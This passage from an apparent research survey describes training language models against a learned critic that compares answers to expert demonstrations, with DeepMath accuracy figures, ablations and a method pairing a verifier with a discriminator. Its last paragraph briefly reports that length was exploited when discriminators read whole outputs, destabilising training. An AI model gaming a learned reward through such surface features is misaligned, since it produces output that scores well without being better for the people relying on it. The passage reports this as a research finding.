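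The critic can also choose between two of the policy's own answers. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and had the critic compare them in a knockout tournament. This raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 53.6% and that of a 3-billion-parameter version from 49.1% to 57.9%. The critic had trained only on pairs in which one answer was the expert's, but the tournament included no expert answers, so it must have learned something about correctness that did not depend on recognising the expert. Learning this from demonstrations may be easier in mathematics, where an answer leaves less room for personal style and the expert's is nearly always right.

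These gains depended on several design details. On DeepMath, the smallest model scored 41.3% with the full method and 35.7% with SFT. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without the tie option, to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, and to 35.4% without a store of earlier answers, which keeps the critic from getting worse at judging them. PARED also continues to train on older responses, because it keeps its initial data when refitting.

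Even when a program can check whether an answer is right, demonstrations can show how a good answer should be written. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. According to Wiliński and colleagues, a discriminator compares the policy's outputs with demonstrations throughout training, and its score counts only for outputs that pass the verifier. Length was a problem here too, because discriminators that read whole stories exploited it and made training unstable. Training was more stable with discriminators that used summarised features.
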